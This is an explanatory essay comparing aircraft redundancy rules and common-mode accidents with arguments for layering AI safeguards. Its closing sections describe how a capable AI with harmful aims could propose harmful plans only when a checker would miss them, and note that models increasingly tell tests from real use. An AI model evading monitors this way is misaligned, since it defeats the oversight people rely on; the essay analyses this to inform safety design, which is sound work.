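# Aircraft redundancy as a model for layered AI safety measures

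## How are aircraft designed to survive the failure of a part?

Redundancy in engineering means having more than one independent way to perform the same function. Aircraft designers combine it with other techniques so that the failure of one part does not bring down an airliner. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have used the same reasoning to argue for several imperfect safeguards in place of one perfect one. How well the reasoning applies to AI depends a good deal on what "independent" means in aircraft design, and on how much work engineers do to establish that parts are independent.

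On 20 February 2021, United Airlines Flight 328, a twin-engine Boeing 777 bound from Denver to Honolulu, was climbing through 12,500 feet when a fan blade in its right engine broke off. The engine then shed its inlet lip and parts of its cowling, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. A passenger's video shows fire still burning under the cowling about 11 minutes later. The crew flew back to Denver, and the NTSB's *Investigative Update* (2021) recorded no injuries among the 229 passengers and 10 crew.

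On Flight 328, the left engine was the redundant element. Both engines run throughout a normal flight, and either can carry the load alone. Other backups, such as emergency generators, sit idle until something goes wrong. Both arrangements are part of fail-safe design, in which designers assume that parts will fail and keep any single failure from being catastrophic. Independence means that the failure of one element does not change the probability that another fails. The passengers on Flight 328 needed the left engine to be independent of the failed one, and the broken blade did not stop it.

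Defense in depth is a related idea that people often confuse with redundancy. Redundancy duplicates a function, as a second engine does, while defense in depth sets different barriers against the same harm, so that one can fail without the harm occurring. For a crash after an engine failure, the barriers include limits on how long a fan blade may stay in service, the second engine, the crew's emergency procedure, and the airplane's ability to land with no engine running. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) design rules for large airplanes, requires that pilots be able to control an airplane whose engines have all failed, and to land or ditch it, without exceptional skill or strength. The ability to glide doesn't replace thrust, but it helps when one cause stops both engines.

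### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea its theoretical form in 1956, while working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result most of them produced. Duplication was already an old practice. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how regulators use redundancy, argues that the system's ability to recognize when to rely on its duplicates was new.

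A small calculation shows the gain. Take three machines that each give a wrong answer 1 time in 100, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The trio therefore errs about 3 times in 10,000, although no machine in it does better than 1 in 100.

With two elements, either of which can do the whole job, the arithmetic is simpler still. The system fails only if both fail, and for independent elements the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities. Downer works the case of two elements that each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period:

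0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

Adding one backup has cut the chance of failure ten-thousandfold. Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid here only because the failures are independent. In general, the first element's failure probability must be multiplied by the probability that the backup fails given that the first element already has, which testing the backup alone does not measure.

Regulators have a second use for this arithmetic. Engineers can test a component enough to show that it fails about once in 10,000 trials, but they cannot feasibly run enough trials to show a failure rate of one in 100 million. If two redundant components each fail about once in 10,000 trials, engineers can multiply those rates to argue for the lower one. This is why Downer treats redundancy as a way of demonstrating reliability as well as achieving it. The critics he cites mostly accept redundancy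 as a design tool but object to how engineers and regulators use it in calculations.

Redundancy also requires extra machinery to manage it. When an airliner engine fails, an electronic supervisor has to sense the failure, cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and compensate for the missing thrust. That supervisor can fail too, and giving it a backup would require another supervisor to manage the pair.

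### The rule for large airplanes

The central US requirement is section 25.1309(b) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The FAA explains it in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers may follow the circular to show that they comply, or propose another method.

Analysis starts with failure conditions, which are states of the airplane that one or more failures cause or contribute to. The manufacturer sorts these conditions by severity, and more severe conditions must be rarer.

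| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Approximate ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
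| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

An "extremely improbable" condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type. An imaginary fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 50,000 hours, would fly 50 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the ceiling would occur 0.05 times on average over that fleet's life.

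A catastrophic condition has to pass a further test. Besides being extremely improbable, it must not result from a single failure.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. All such causes together therefore had a budget of one in 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total turned out to be onerous, so the regulator assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

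1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in *System Design Analysis* (1982), and US guidance has kept it since. Every input is a round number, and the hundred was chosen for convenience. The FAA defends the result on the grounds that airplanes designed with these numbers and the fail-safe techniques together have been acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the number is not enough where experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

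### Why one test would not do

The ban on single failures requires designers to assume that a critical part, such as a valve, fails on some flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the airplane survives. If manufacturers only had to meet the numerical limit, one could rely on a single critical valve by calculating that it fails less than once in a billion hours. No experiment could check that claim, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the FAA concedes that data on component failure rates are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates.

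The ban would not be enough on its own. Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand hours would satisfy it, because losing either one is harmless. But if they fail independently, both will fail within the same hour about once in a million hours, which is a thousand times more often than allowed.

US regulators first judged systems by a "single fault" criterion. The FAA later called that name a misnomer, because engineers also had to consider hidden faults and any further faults that the first one caused. As airplanes acquired more functions whose loss would be fatal, the FAA extended the rule to multiple faults in 1970 and added numbers to it in 1982.

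Some in the industry think the ban should have exceptions. When the FAA proposed a companion rule on how system failures affect the airplane's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing wanted them included. The FAA included them, arguing that it has never accepted a single failure as extremely improbable in general and that excluding them would reduce safety. It does allow a narrow exception under 25.1309, for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally say will not happen. Manufacturers may not use probability calculations to show that a failure qualifies.

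### What counts as a single failure

The FAA defines a single failure as any failure, or any set of failures, that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other", so a manufacturer can't satisfy the ban just by adding a second part. Two hydraulic channels count as two only after the manufacturer has shown that whatever disables one will leave the other working. Until then, if losing both would be catastrophic, the design violates the ban, however low the probability calculated by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

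This puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A regulator who doubts that two channels are independent does not have to name the cause that would take out both. The FAA is frank about the reason for asking, which is that safety assessments often assume independence that "may not exist in the practical sense". Engineers make the case through three kinds of study:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the airplane area by area, looking for equipment whose failure could harm its neighbors.
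- Particular risk analysis takes an outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tire or a lightning strike, and traces everything it could affect at once.
- Common mode analysis checks the assumed independence of failures against shared errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance.

Safety analyses do not assign a probability to every cause of failure. The FAA does not count a design mistake as a failure, though a mistake may cause one, and it accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. For those systems, manufacturers rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of setting requirements and checking the design against them, with more rigor where the consequences of failure are worse. Analyses do not assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes either, because the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible. If the crew can recognize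 the problem and the necessary action does not overload them, the analysis may assume they perform it correctly. A final estimate of one in a billion can therefore depend partly on the crew responding correctly, even though nobody has estimated how likely that is.

### Redundancy among eleven techniques

The FAA lists redundancy as one of eleven techniques for fail-safe design and warns that using any one of them alone is "seldom adequate". The other ten are built-in quality with limits on service life, isolation, proven reliability, failure warning, crew procedures, checkability, limits on a failure's effects, designed failure paths, safety margins, and tolerance of foreseeable human error. Several of these serve largely to make redundancy effective.

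Isolation uses physical separation or partitions between systems to keep the failure of one element from causing the failure of another. A second hydraulic line adds little protection if it runs through the same duct as the first, because whatever cuts the duct can cut both. A designed failure path controls what happens when a part breaks, so that the consequences are tolerable. For example, a household fuse blows before the wiring is damaged.

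A failure warning alerts the crew that they are flying on the backup, so that they can land early or avoid putting more strain on the remaining parts. The warning has to come while the airplane and crew can still prevent a catastrophe. The warning system can also fail. If a failure would be catastrophic without the crew's knowledge, the combination of that failure and a failed warning has to be extremely improbable. The FAA treats loss of the warning alone as a major failure condition unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The assessment also covers false alarms.

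Checkability is the capability to check a component's condition. It matters most for equipment that does nothing on an ordinary flight.

### Failures that nobody notices

A latent failure is one that is not detected or announced when it occurs. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had two slides, one doing most of the work and the other in reserve. The FAA objected in 1995 that the reserve slide could fail unnoticed and leave the airplane, which nominally still had a backup, one further failure from disaster for long periods.

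Until 2024, US rules allowed the FAA to certify an airplane in which a latent (hidden) failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and otherwise minimize the time they can persist. The strictest limits cover catastrophes that need only two failures, where either could stay latent for more than one flight. In these cases, the manufacturer must show that adding fault tolerance is impractical. The total probability of the latent failures that could combine with a given active failure must be at most 1 in 1,000. Once a latent failure is present, the chance of catastrophe must be remote, about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.

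The FAA gives a case that just meets the overall ceiling. A latent failure is present 1 time in 1,000, and the second failure occurs once in a million flight hours:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

If the second failure is ten times as frequent, the latent one has to be ten times as rare, at 1 in 10,000.

These extra limits are needed because the product is an average. In the case above, one airplane in 1,000 has no working backup. Its passengers face a risk of one in a million per hour, a thousand times the ceiling, and the crew has no indication that the backup has failed. Without a separate limit on latency, a manufacturer could pair a very reliable primary part with a backup that was often out of order and still produce an acceptable average.

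In one of the FAA's worked examples of such a pair, the working part fails once in 10 million hours. The hidden failure arises 4 times in a million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present can reach 0.000004 × 1,000, or 4 in 1,000. The combination is rare enough to meet the one-in-a-billion guideline, but the design is still unacceptable because the probability of the hidden failure can exceed the permitted 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would bring it down to that limit. The FAA prefers a monitor that reports the fault at once, and regards periodic checks as an undesirable substitute wherever a practical and reliable monitor exists.

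## Why do aircraft backups sometimes fail together?

Multiplying the failure probabilities of components gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. In several accidents, one cause disabled components that engineers had treated as independent. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and aviation documents also use the term "common-cause failure". The cause may be an environmental condition, damage from a neighboring part, a design error shared by every copy, or a maintenance mistake repeated on every copy.

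### Four accidents

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Jakarta when it flew into ash from the volcano Galunggung. All four engines took in the ash and stopped, as a fifth would have. The crew restarted one engine at about 13,000 feet and then the others, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-236B G-BDXH, Thursday 24 June 1982*, and all 262 people aboard survived. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), investigators of this and a similar encounter found that the engines restarted only because the gliding airplane happened to descend out of the cloud. Airlines already knew ash mainly as something that scoured cockpit windows and blocked the tubes that sense airspeed. Downer writes that they considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument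 fault.

The DC-10 that flew as United Airlines Flight 232 on 19 July 1989 had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. The manufacturer had kept the systems and their fluid separate. When a fan disk in the tail engine burst during cruise, the debris disabled all three. The pilots steered for about 44 minutes by varying the thrust of the two wing engines, but crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people aboard, 112 died. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all considered a total hydraulic loss too remote to need a procedure. The investigators saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems. They wanted research into backup controls with a different source of power that would still work if every hydraulic line were lost.

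A software error shared by the active and standby units that measured its position and motion destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Both units had the same hardware and ran the same software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, a rocket that built up horizontal speed more slowly. About 37 seconds into the flight, a calculation that served no purpose after liftoff failed because a value related to horizontal speed was too large for the 16-bit format the program was converting it to. The standby unit detected the error and shut itself down, and the active unit did the same within the next 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer then treated that unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

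Neither of Ariane 5's inertial reference units had broken when they shut down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdowns to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Switching off a unit and using its backup makes sense when a chip fails at random, but an identical backup has the same design errors. The board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of halting. It also found that the specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, that nobody had tested the units against it, and that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

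Airliners have also had software failures of this kind. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight-control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that the software had by then supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another known case.

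The same maintenance error affected all three engines of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011 that left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983. Overnight, two mechanics had replaced each engine's magnetic plug, which collects metal particles from the oil as a warning of wear. They divided the engines between them, but one of them had drawn all three plugs from the stock room. Each plug came in a sealed bag with a tag marking it ready for service. Both men assumed that the rubber seals were already on, but none of the plugs had them. The mechanics turned each engine with its starter for about 10 seconds to check for leaks and saw none.

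The oil drained during the flight. The crew shut down the center engine when its oil pressure fell, and soon the gauges for all three engines read zero. The pilots told controllers that the gauges were probably faulty, because the chance of a real triple loss was "almost nil". The captain later put it at "one in millions". That would have been a fair estimate for three unrelated leaks. Then the other two engines failed, and the airplane glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted the center engine and landed with nobody hurt. The NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) blamed management and supervisors as well as the mechanics. The NTSB counted 12 other oil-loss incidents at the airline on the same type of engine since September 1981, including three caused by plugs installed without seals.

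### A function that relied on one sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when that angle was too high, used only one of them on each flight. False readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

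The ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions. In its safety assessment, Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it promptly. That classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that incorrect assumptions about the crew's response had made this reliance look acceptable. The NTSB reported the same year that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other alarms that a bad sensor would trigger, so the test pilots had an easier problem to diagnose than the crews who died.

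The airplane had a second sensor that could have provided redundancy, but the classification removed the requirement to use it. That classification depended on an untested estimate of human behavior. FAA guidance now tells manufacturers that count on crew action to also consider what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing. Its 2024 revision also carries out Congress's instruction, in a 2020 law, to have manufacturers document pilot response times more clearly.

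### The arithmetic of shared causes

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put common causes into the calculation. They take some fraction β of each element's failures to come from causes that strike all the elements at once, and treat the remaining failures as independent. If each of n elements fails with probability p, the probability of losing all of them is approximately:

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

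The first term is the shared cause and the second is the coincidence of separate failures. Take two channels that each fail 1 time in 10,000, with 1% of failures shared:

0.01 × 0.0001 + (0.99 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000001 + 0.00000001

The channels fail together about once in a million, a hundred times more often than the 1 in 100 million expected if they failed independently. Adding a third channel cuts the chance that all of them fail independently to about one in a trillion, but it doesn't change the chance of a shared failure, so the total stays at about one in a million. From there, a designer can improve the system only by making the channels more reliable or by reducing β, the fraction of failures that are shared. To reach one in a billion with channels this reliable, β would have to be at most about 1 in 100,000.

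β is also hard to measure. In this example a million trials would produce about 100 failures of any one channel, enough for a decent estimate of p, but only about one joint failure. The formula is crude as well, since it supposes that a shared cause always disables every element.

Extra elements can also do harm. Downer imagines an airplane that can fly on one engine, with engines that fail independently on 1 flight in 10. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the airplane. The airplane is lost if any engine explodes, or if all the engines stop without exploding. Each engine therefore has a 0.01 chance of exploding and a 0.09 chance of merely stopping:

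Two engines: (1 − 0.99²) + 0.09² = 0.0199 + 0.0081 = 0.0280

Four engines: (1 − 0.99⁴) + 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.03940 + 0.00007 = 0.03947

The chance of catastrophe is about 2.8% with two engines, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four, so two is the safest number. Going from two engines to four almost eliminates the risk of losing all thrust, but it doubles the number of engines that can explode and so nearly doubles the risk that one does.

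The result depends on how often failures are destructive. If only 1 failure in 100 were an explosion, the four-engine airplane would be safer, with a risk of 0.4% compared with 1.2% for the two-engine one. Boeing has nevertheless used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than it would be with more.

### Building the backup differently

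Redundant elements are less likely to share a fault if they are built differently, an approach called design diversity. A manufacturer can give the same task to separate teams and hope that their designs diverge, or it can require the teams to use different methods or programming languages. It can also have the elements work from different inputs. For example, aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation, and whatever blocks a pressure sensor usually won't affect the satellite signal.

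John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how much independence separate teams provide in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defense system, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

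Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of them. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 125 cases where two or more failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with great statistical confidence. The students had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made mistakes in the same places.

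Ashmore and colleagues raise the objection that students don't write software the way aircraft manufacturers do, and note that it applies equally to a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of over 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. That study found that using different languages made the programs' failures less alike, but that the benefit of having several versions shrank as the individual programs became more reliable. This is awkward for aviation, where diversity is meant to add protection to software that is already very reliable.

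A second team also doesn't help when the specification is wrong. Two independently written programs for Ariane 5 could both have failed, because the specification did not include the rocket's trajectory. Using different engine designs has a similar limit, because engineers build them around a shared idea of normal conditions. Downer's example is a 20-pound swan, which will strain any engine designed for birds under 4 pounds.

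In the experiments Downer cites, diverse elements were still safer than identical ones, though less safe than independent elements would have been. Engineers lack a good way to calculate how much safety diversity adds. The main software standard for airliners, DO-178C, acknowledges that the degree of dissimilarity usually can't be measured, and manufacturers generally treat dissimilar software as protection on top of their other assurance work.

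### How people respond to having a backup

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites might make them less secure. Downer applies two of Sagan's mechanisms to aircraft. The first is social shirking, in which each of several people responsible for a task assumes that someone else will do it. The second is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

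The first effect could be large. As a made-up example, suppose a single inspector catches 90% of cracks. Two equally good, independent inspectors would miss only 1%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 70%, the pair misses 9%, which is barely better than the 10% one careful inspector would miss. If each catches 65%, the pair misses about 12%, which is worse than one careful inspector.

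The airline's inspectors checked Flight 232's fan disk about a year before it burst and passed it, though it probably had a crack almost half an inch long at the time. The NTSB noted that the industry's inspection process had little redundancy against human error and recommended a "second set of eyes" for critical parts. How much a second inspector adds depends on whether the first stays as careful as when working alone.

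Designers can also relax when a system has a backup. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA knew there was a problem with the rubber O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster joints. Downer, drawing on Diane Vaughan's history of the disaster, suggests that engineers were reassured because each ring had a second one behind it and no failure had yet breached both. Someone who measures how well one safeguard works on its own, then adds a second, therefore cannot assume that the first will keep performing as measured. This does not make redundancy a bad idea in general, and Sagan's argument includes no estimate of how often people relax.

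### Can anyone demonstrate independence?

Downer's main criticism is that engineers cannot prove by testing that redundant channels fail independently. Engineers cannot test a system for one failure in a billion hours, so they multiply the failure probabilities of its channels, which requires the channels to be independent. To measure independence directly, they would have to run the channels together and count joint failures, which at the required level are as rare as the system failures they could not test for in the first place.

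The problem extends beyond redundant parts. An aircraft can survive an engine failure while the rudder works, and may survive a rudder system failure while both engines run, so a complete calculation would have to include the two failing together, along with an indefinite number of other combinations. Engineers search for such interactions, but Downer argues that nobody can calculate how many they have missed.

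The best defense of aviation's approach is that engineers also look for specific links between channels, rather than only multiplying their failure probabilities. This is called common-cause analysis, and the FAA gives manufacturers a list of things to check, including fluid leaks, local fires, excessive voltage, lost cooling, and sensors that feed several systems. Engine bursts like the one on Flight 232 fall under separate rules. In 1988, a year before that accident and almost 20 years after wide-body jets began flying, the FAA published guidance on the angles and energy of flying engine fragments so that designers could route critical lines accordingly.

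To fly twin-engine airplanes far out over oceans, an airline must also have different people do the same job on each engine. This guards against one person repeating a mistake. But in the Eastern case, two mechanics had divided the engines, and all three still had the same fault because the plugs came from one place and both men trusted the same tag.

Accident investigations reveal many of the shared causes of failure that analysis misses. After Flight 855, Eastern began issuing the seals in separate packages and required mechanics to turn each engine for at least 30 seconds when checking for leaks. The FAA ordered changes to the DC-10's hydraulics after Flight 232, and international bodies wrote guidelines on volcanic ash after 1982. Each fix addressed a shared cause that engineers had overlooked or underrated, but only after that cause had stopped several engines or killed people.

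The last part of the reply is that aircraft designs change slowly. Regulators want new airliners to resemble their predecessors closely, so that decades of service data still apply. Downer accepts that aircraft generally turn out about as safe as regulators predict. He thinks this is because of the service record and the similarity between designs, and that the redundancy calculations contribute relatively little. So the reply is a good defense of aircraft, but anyone who makes it concedes much of Downer's point about the calculations.

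Service experience also has limits. If something has never happened in N flights, its rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. For the A330 software, 8.7 million uneventful flight cycles would have supported a claim of less than about 1 in 3 million per flight, which is much weaker than a claim of one in a billion. Experience is also a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. Ariane 5's software had worked well on Ariane 4, and its engineers kept the unneeded calculation partly because they thought it unwise to change something that worked. Finally, someone has to act on the record, and Eastern's managers did not do so adequately after a dozen warnings.

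Few complex technologies have as long or as costly a history as civil aircraft. Downer argues that where designs change faster and there is less operating experience, regulators have to rely much more directly on redundancy calculations, and any error in the assumption that backups fail independently matters more.

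## How do AI safety writers argue from redundancy, and what do critics answer?

AI developers have no safety method that works every time, and many writers conclude that they should use several at once. A safeguard is any one measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system, in training, in use or in the organization around it. The argument for combining safeguards has three premises:

1. No known safeguard is reliable enough to depend on alone.
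2. Developers can put several safeguards on the same system.
3. Harm occurs only if all of them fail.

AI safety writers who argue from redundancy conclude that a stack of safeguards is much safer than any single layer. How much safer depends on whether the layers fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) question whether AI safeguards do, but they also calculate the risk for layers that fail independently. One technique that fails 1 time in 100 leaves a risk of 1 in 100, while five such techniques leave 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

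*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the same rule for attacks, multiplying the probabilities that each layer misses one. It also complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A more cautious conclusion is that extra layers help as long as they don't always fail together. This doesn't require multiplication, and most of the critics' objections don't refute it.

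### Who makes the argument

In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks (2025) lists redundancy and defense in depth among eight principles of safe design. His example of redundancy is a car's handbrake, which can slow the car if the foot brake fails. For AI, he suggests a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral theories negotiate and vote on what a system should do, so that no one theory dictates the answer in an extreme case. This resembles von Neumann's majority vote among unreliable machines.

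He illustrates defense in depth with the Swiss cheese model, which represents safeguards as stacked slices of cheese and their weaknesses as holes. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

Hendrycks then puts numbers on three slices. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" discourages actions that reduce human wellbeing, and AI watchdogs monitor the model in use. He supposes that each layer removes 90% of the risk that remains:

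0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Three layers reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000 if each catches 90% of the misbehavior that remains after the earlier layers. A developer who tests a watchdog on its own may find that it catches 90% of all misbehavior, but the cases that reach it in practice are the ones that got past the other layers, and those may be unusually hard to catch. If the second and third layers each catch only half of what reaches them, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 1 in 40.

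The layers also have to cover the same harm. Refusing harmful requests does not stop a model from causing harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, because there is no harmful request to refuse. Only two of Hendrycks's layers protect against that kind of harm, so by his own numbers the risk is 1 in 100.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that act on their own, describes layers as complements that can't replace one another. For example, limits on an agent's actions cannot fully undo the effect of data that an attacker has poisoned, and reliable inputs do not remove the need for those limits. This is a good reason to have both, but it counts against the third premise, because if each layer addresses a different failure mode, some harms have to get past only one or two layers.

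Hendrycks acknowledges that safety engineers largely regard the Swiss cheese model and others like it as too simple. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because sensors on its legs registered the legs unfolding as a touchdown, and the software switched off the thrusters before the craft had landed.

Companies and international bodies usually make the cautious claim. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI's post "How we think about safety and alignment" lists defense in depth as a core principle. Anthropic and Microsoft have also said in safety documents that they intend to use it. The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), a government-backed review of the evidence, found that developers were combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. For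 example, a company might train a model to refuse harmful prompts, filter its inputs and outputs, and track its use after release.

According to a passage that the law firm Hogan Lovells quotes from the full 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, layering safeguards means that when one fails, the rest "may still prevent harm". This is a much weaker claim than one based on multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities. In the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond AI companies to society at large. Their layers against AI-assisted biological attacks include screening of synthetic DNA orders, outbreak detection networks, and vaccine stockpiles. These could still work after every safeguard on the model had failed, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how effective such measures are against AI risks.

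Few of these writers cite aircraft redundancy. Hendrycks uses the examples of car brakes and precautions against viruses. The review questions on his book's website, *Safe Design Principles*, illustrate redundancy with the many wires in a suspension bridge's cables, and mention an airliner only for its locked cockpit door, as an example of limiting access. Other advocates also cite bridges, which engineers build with wide margins and spare supports because nobody can build an indestructible one. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a Swiss cheese diagram in the 2026 edition of the international report.

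*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends redundancy in the narrow sense of running several identical or equivalent AI components in parallel, such as controllers for a power grid. This protects against one copy crashing or getting overloaded. But copies of one model share its flaws, just as Ariane 5's two navigation units shared a software error, so a spare copy helps little when the model itself is wrong.

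### "Use two engines"

One early exchange about airplanes took place around 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum where people debated AI safety, in a thread called *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety organization. Participants argued over whether anyone could design a safe AI before knowing how to build a generally capable one. Someone had said that designing a safe airplane requires knowing how to make one that flies.

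One commenter thought that how to make airplanes safe would have been obvious even before the Wright brothers: "Use lots of cushions, use two engines, make everything redundant actually". Another replied that making everything redundant effectively is difficult and probably depends on the specific aircraft. The second commenter also argued that redundancy is of limited use unless engineers already know the conditions in which the airplane flies properly, precisely enough to decide when to ground it. Others said that designers would hardly have predicted spins or flutter, a dangerous vibration of the structure, without building airplanes. The first commenter conceded that the remark was "straight-up wrong", but still thought the analogy with AI was too loose to be useful.

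The second commenter made the stronger argument about airplanes. A designer can decide to have two hydraulic systems before designing the rest of the aircraft, but can't keep them independent without knowing where the lines run and what might burst beside them. The equivalent for AI is knowing how a particular model fails and which safeguards the same fault would disable. Developers can plan to have several safeguards before they know this, but they can't quantify how much protection the combination provides.

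### Random faults and deliberate attacks

People later argued online about using one AI to check another. Skeptics objected that people would want an AI checker only where they couldn't spot the problems themselves, so they wouldn't notice if the checker went wrong. An engineer answered that computers have overseen other computers for decades. Most microprocessors have a watchdog that restarts them when they freeze, and a simple program can check a route that a far more complicated program has planned.

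The engineer multiplied the probability that the first AI fails by the probability that the second misses the failure. Suppose the first AI produces a harmful plan 1 time in 1,000, and the checker misses 1 harmful plan in 100:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The risk falls to 1 in 100,000. The checker can also have a narrow job, which makes it easier to get right. If the checker fails while the first AI is working properly, it does no harm.

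Critics replied that this calculation suits random faults. A checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, reveals nearly all accidental changes to the file, but it is useless against somebody who alters the file and then computes a new checksum to match. A capable AI with harmful aims, or a human attacker, would likewise look for plans that the checker misses. In the example, if the first AI proposes a harmful plan only when it will get past the checker, the checker's miss rate for those plans is close to 100%. The risk goes back up to about 1 in 1,000, even though the checker would still catch 99% of randomly chosen harmful plans in a test.

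Advocates of layering can partly answer this by pointing out that an AI may not know exactly which safeguards surround it, and that trying to find out could trigger one. Some safeguards restrict its computing power or access, making it less able to defeat the others. But secrecy is hard to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and human attackers can often try again after a failed attempt. Researchers have shown that attackers can defeat layered safeguards on AI models.

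A checker can also be unreliable without hostile intent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, test and defend. If the models are alike, they can all miss the same defect, and the only evidence that the software is sound comes from those same models. The paper proposes that a human expert verify the results independently.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

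If an attacker can defeat any layer below a certain strength, adding more such layers achieves little. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop an intelligence agency that exploits flaws unknown to their makers. Some critics therefore prefer to put most of the effort into one very secure layer. The safety argument for a single layer is also easier to check. Hendrycks himself warns that additional defenses make a system more complex and can interact in unexpected ways.

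Safety engineers answer that adding a barrier doesn't require weakening another. They make each barrier as good as they can, then add more in case one has a flaw that nobody has found. The FAA's rules follow this approach by combining a numerical limit with the ban on single failures.

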